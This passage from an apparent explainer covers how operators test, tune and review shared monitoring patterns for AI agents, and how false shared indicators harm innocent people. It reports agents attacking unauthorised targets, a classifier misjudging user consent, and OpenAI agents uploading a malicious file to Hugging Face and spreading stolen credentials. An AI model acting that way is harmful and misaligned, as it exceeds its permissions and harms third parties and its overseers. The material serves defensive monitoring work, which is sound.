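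A security company then adopts the pattern. Its clients pay it to test their networks, and 3,000 of its 10,000 runs consist of exactly these steps. Two other runs are harmful because the agent attacked a company that had not hired it. The pattern flags both, along with 2,700 of the legitimate tests:

2 ÷ 2,702 ≈ 0.07%

The permitted and forbidden runs contain the same actions, so a stricter pattern would not solve this. The runs differ in whether the target agreed to the test, which did not matter in the sealed environment because no outside target was allowed. The security company needs to add a list of its clients' permitted addresses and flag only connections to other machines. If the list were out of date for 20 legitimate tests, the company would get 22 alarms, a manageable number, with a precision of 9%.

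Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own monitors. It does not use its cyber classifiers or auto mode in hacking evaluations because it finds they flag too much there.

A separate test suggests that a classifier can perform badly on unfamiliar work. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios about administering software systems, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Auto mode stopped 27 of 142 harmful actions (19%) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%), so users could not infer from a block whether an action was harmful.

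Precision in that experiment was still 55%, simply because more than half of the actions were harmful. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.1%. The instructions varied in how specific they were across scenarios, and an AI model did much of the labelling, with some human checks, so the results may not represent everyday use. They still give operators good reason to distrust a precision figure reported without the base rate of harmful actions.

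A design like auto mode's could reduce false positives from shared patterns. Auto mode's instructions are the same for everyone except for spaces where each user lists trusted services, forbidden actions and exceptions. At first it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. The sender of a shared pattern could similarly describe the behaviour and leave a marked space for the recipient's permissions.

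### Adopting a shared pattern

The imaginary operator with 10,000 runs a day might adopt the pattern based on EchoLeak. This pattern flags an agent that reads outside text and then sends private data out.

An operator should first run the shared pattern on its own logs. If the pattern flags 3,000 of the 300,000 runs from the past 30 days, staff could read a random 100, which would take about 50 hours. If none of the 100 is harmful, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the flagged runs are harmful. The sample would also show what the false alarms have in common. For example, most might come from an agent that emails invoices to clients' accountants.

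The operator could then add an exception for invoices sent to an accountant's registered address. An exception for any email that mentions an accountant would be too broad, because an attacker could include that word. The operator should test the revised pattern on logs from a different month, since an exception that fits one month may not fit the next.

Old logs are of little use for measuring recall if nobody knows which runs were harmful, so the replay should include some known cases, such as attacks on a practice mailbox. OpenAI tested its monitor for long runs in a similar way, by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It also warns that the model did not necessarily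 repeat the original action, so a replay with no alert does not always mean that the monitor failed.

The next step is to run the pattern on live work for perhaps two weeks, with the monitor recording alarms but not blocking anything or notifying users. This can expose problems that a replay would miss, such as a check that finishes only after the agent has sent the email being checked. Someone should still read the alarms every day, because one of them might be real.

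The operator can then set the alarm threshold by how many alarms its staff can review. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each alarm can handle 16 in an eight-hour day, which is 0.16% of this operator's runs. A monitor that flagged 1% of runs would need six or seven full-time reviewers. At the base rate in Anthropic's search, even with 16 alarms a day, only about one alarm in 40 would be a real incident, so the reviewer would see one every two or three days.

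In spring 2026, Anthropic's checks were finding flawed training environments faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them, reinstating each one only after it was repaired. Many of the alarms were correct, so a backlog can hide real problems as well as false ones. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags after reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

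A second check lets the operator keep a sensitive first check without sending every alarm to a person. It works best if it uses information that the first check did not have. For the EchoLeak pattern, a fast search could look for private text in outgoing messages, and a language model could then read the user's request to see whether the user wanted to send that text. The model should be able to mark cases as uncertain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses an AI judge that marks whether each case was a "tough call" and whether it was severe. An operator could send severe cases and tough calls to a person and keep a count of the rest.

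The second check will also make mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. An operator should therefore also review a small random sample of the alarms the second check dismisses.

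Every imported pattern needs an expiry date, perhaps 90 days after adoption, because tools and permissions change. Before renewing a pattern, the operator should rerun the replay and the planted attacks. If the pattern no longer catches the planted attacks, the operator should drop it, because it only creates work. A lack of real alarms is not enough reason to drop a pattern, since a serious incident may happen only once in several years.

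Finally, the operator should tell the source how the pattern performed. A useful report would give the pattern's version, the kind of deployment, how many runs were checked and flagged, and how many alarms staff confirmed. It doesn't need transcripts or customer names. With reports from ten operators, the source might discover that the pattern works well for email agents and badly for coding agents, which no operator could have learned alone.

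### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Reviewers cannot always decide in time whether an alarm is real, so an operator also needs a rule for doubtful cases. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule that favours stopping. It aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

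The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want the run to continue. If it had been in force on 27 June and OpenAI had classed that day's alert as severe, staff would have had to pause the evaluation unless they could prove the alert was false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

How much disruption this causes depends on the monitor's precision. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a week, one of them real, and staff can clear three-quarters of the 19 false ones in time. The company would then pause about five harmless activities a week. For an internal experiment, a pause mostly wastes time and computing power, so the rule may be worth using. A hospital could not use the same rule for an agent that orders urgent medication unless a person was ready to take over. The online shop could pause only its agent's ability to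 make refunds and let it keep answering questions.

Thirty minutes can also be too long. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's server returned confidential settings, and by 05:04 its credentials were on the agents' message board. If the upload had triggered the first alert, staff who took the full 30 minutes would have paused the run at 05:05, after the credentials had spread. The rule therefore depends on an alert about an earlier step. For irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, it is safer to block the action first and review it afterwards.

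Staff under pressure to keep an important experiment running may also dismiss a doubtful alert as false. OpenAI's word "conclusively" sets a high standard that needs enforcement. A company could record the evidence for each dismissal and have someone from outside the team check a sample.

### When the wrong person is flagged

A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and it can also lead an operator to suspend a customer's account or report the customer to the police. If the operator shares an indicator, other operators may do the same. Stolen credentials make such mistakes especially likely. For example, an indicator that named the outside account where OpenAI's agents stored files would have helped investigators, but it could also have led other companies to block the account's innocent owner.

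Technology companies have dealt with this problem for much longer when searching for images of child abuse and terrorism. In 2022 The New York Times reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software had flagged the pictures as abuse. Google closed his account, cutting off his email, photographs and phone number, and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

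The pictures were new, so the error apparently came from a classifier, not from a match with a shared database of known images. Any operator that uses a shared classifier could make a similar mistake. Reports can also go wrong after they leave the company. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, about 11% of the reports that Irish police received in 2020 through the main American clearing house for such material did not involve abuse images. The police still kept data on people they had cleared.

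When a database contains an error, software that relies on it repeats the error automatically. Meta, for example, keeps banks of forbidden images and removes posts that match them. One bank wrongly included a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, found in 2022 that 215 users had appealed against the cartoon's removal and that 98% of them had won. But Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, so its software could keep removing copies that reviewers would later restore.

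That bank belonged to one company. Since 2016, large platforms have also shared hashes of terrorist images and videos through a joint database, and each member decides what to do about a match. If members removed matches automatically, one wrong entry could take a lawful image off all their services. And if ten operators suspend a customer because of the same indicator, an eleventh might think ten companies had separately found evidence.

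Every shared indicator should include a record of who reported it, when, on what evidence, and whether anyone else confirmed it independently. Operators that pass the indicator on should keep this record attached, which also makes deliberately false reports easier to trace. An indicator with one unconfirmed source might justify examining a run more closely, but not closing an account.

The affected person needs to know that an automated alert contributed to the decision and how to challenge it. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and have access to the relevant part of the log. The Colombian case shows that restoring one account or post is not enough. A successful appeal should also be reported to whoever maintains the shared entry, and several successful appeals should suspend the entry until someone has checked it.

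The source then has to reach everyone who received the error. An invented correction notice might look like this:

```
CORRECTION     indicator 118, version 2
Status:        withdrawn on 14 November
Original:      account "northgate-build" used to store stolen passwords
Reason:        an agent had broken into the account; its owner was a victim
Provenance:    one report, from operator C, on 2 November; never confirmed
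Sent to:       all 36 operators that received version 1
Action:        stop matching this account, restore any access removed
               because of it, and correct any report to the police
Reply by:      21 November
```

The request for a reply matters because deleting an entry from the central database does not delete the copies. An operator may have added the account name to its own rules or passed it to a supplier. The operator should keep the notice with the original alert, so that an investigator who finds the alert a year later does not accuse the account's owner again.
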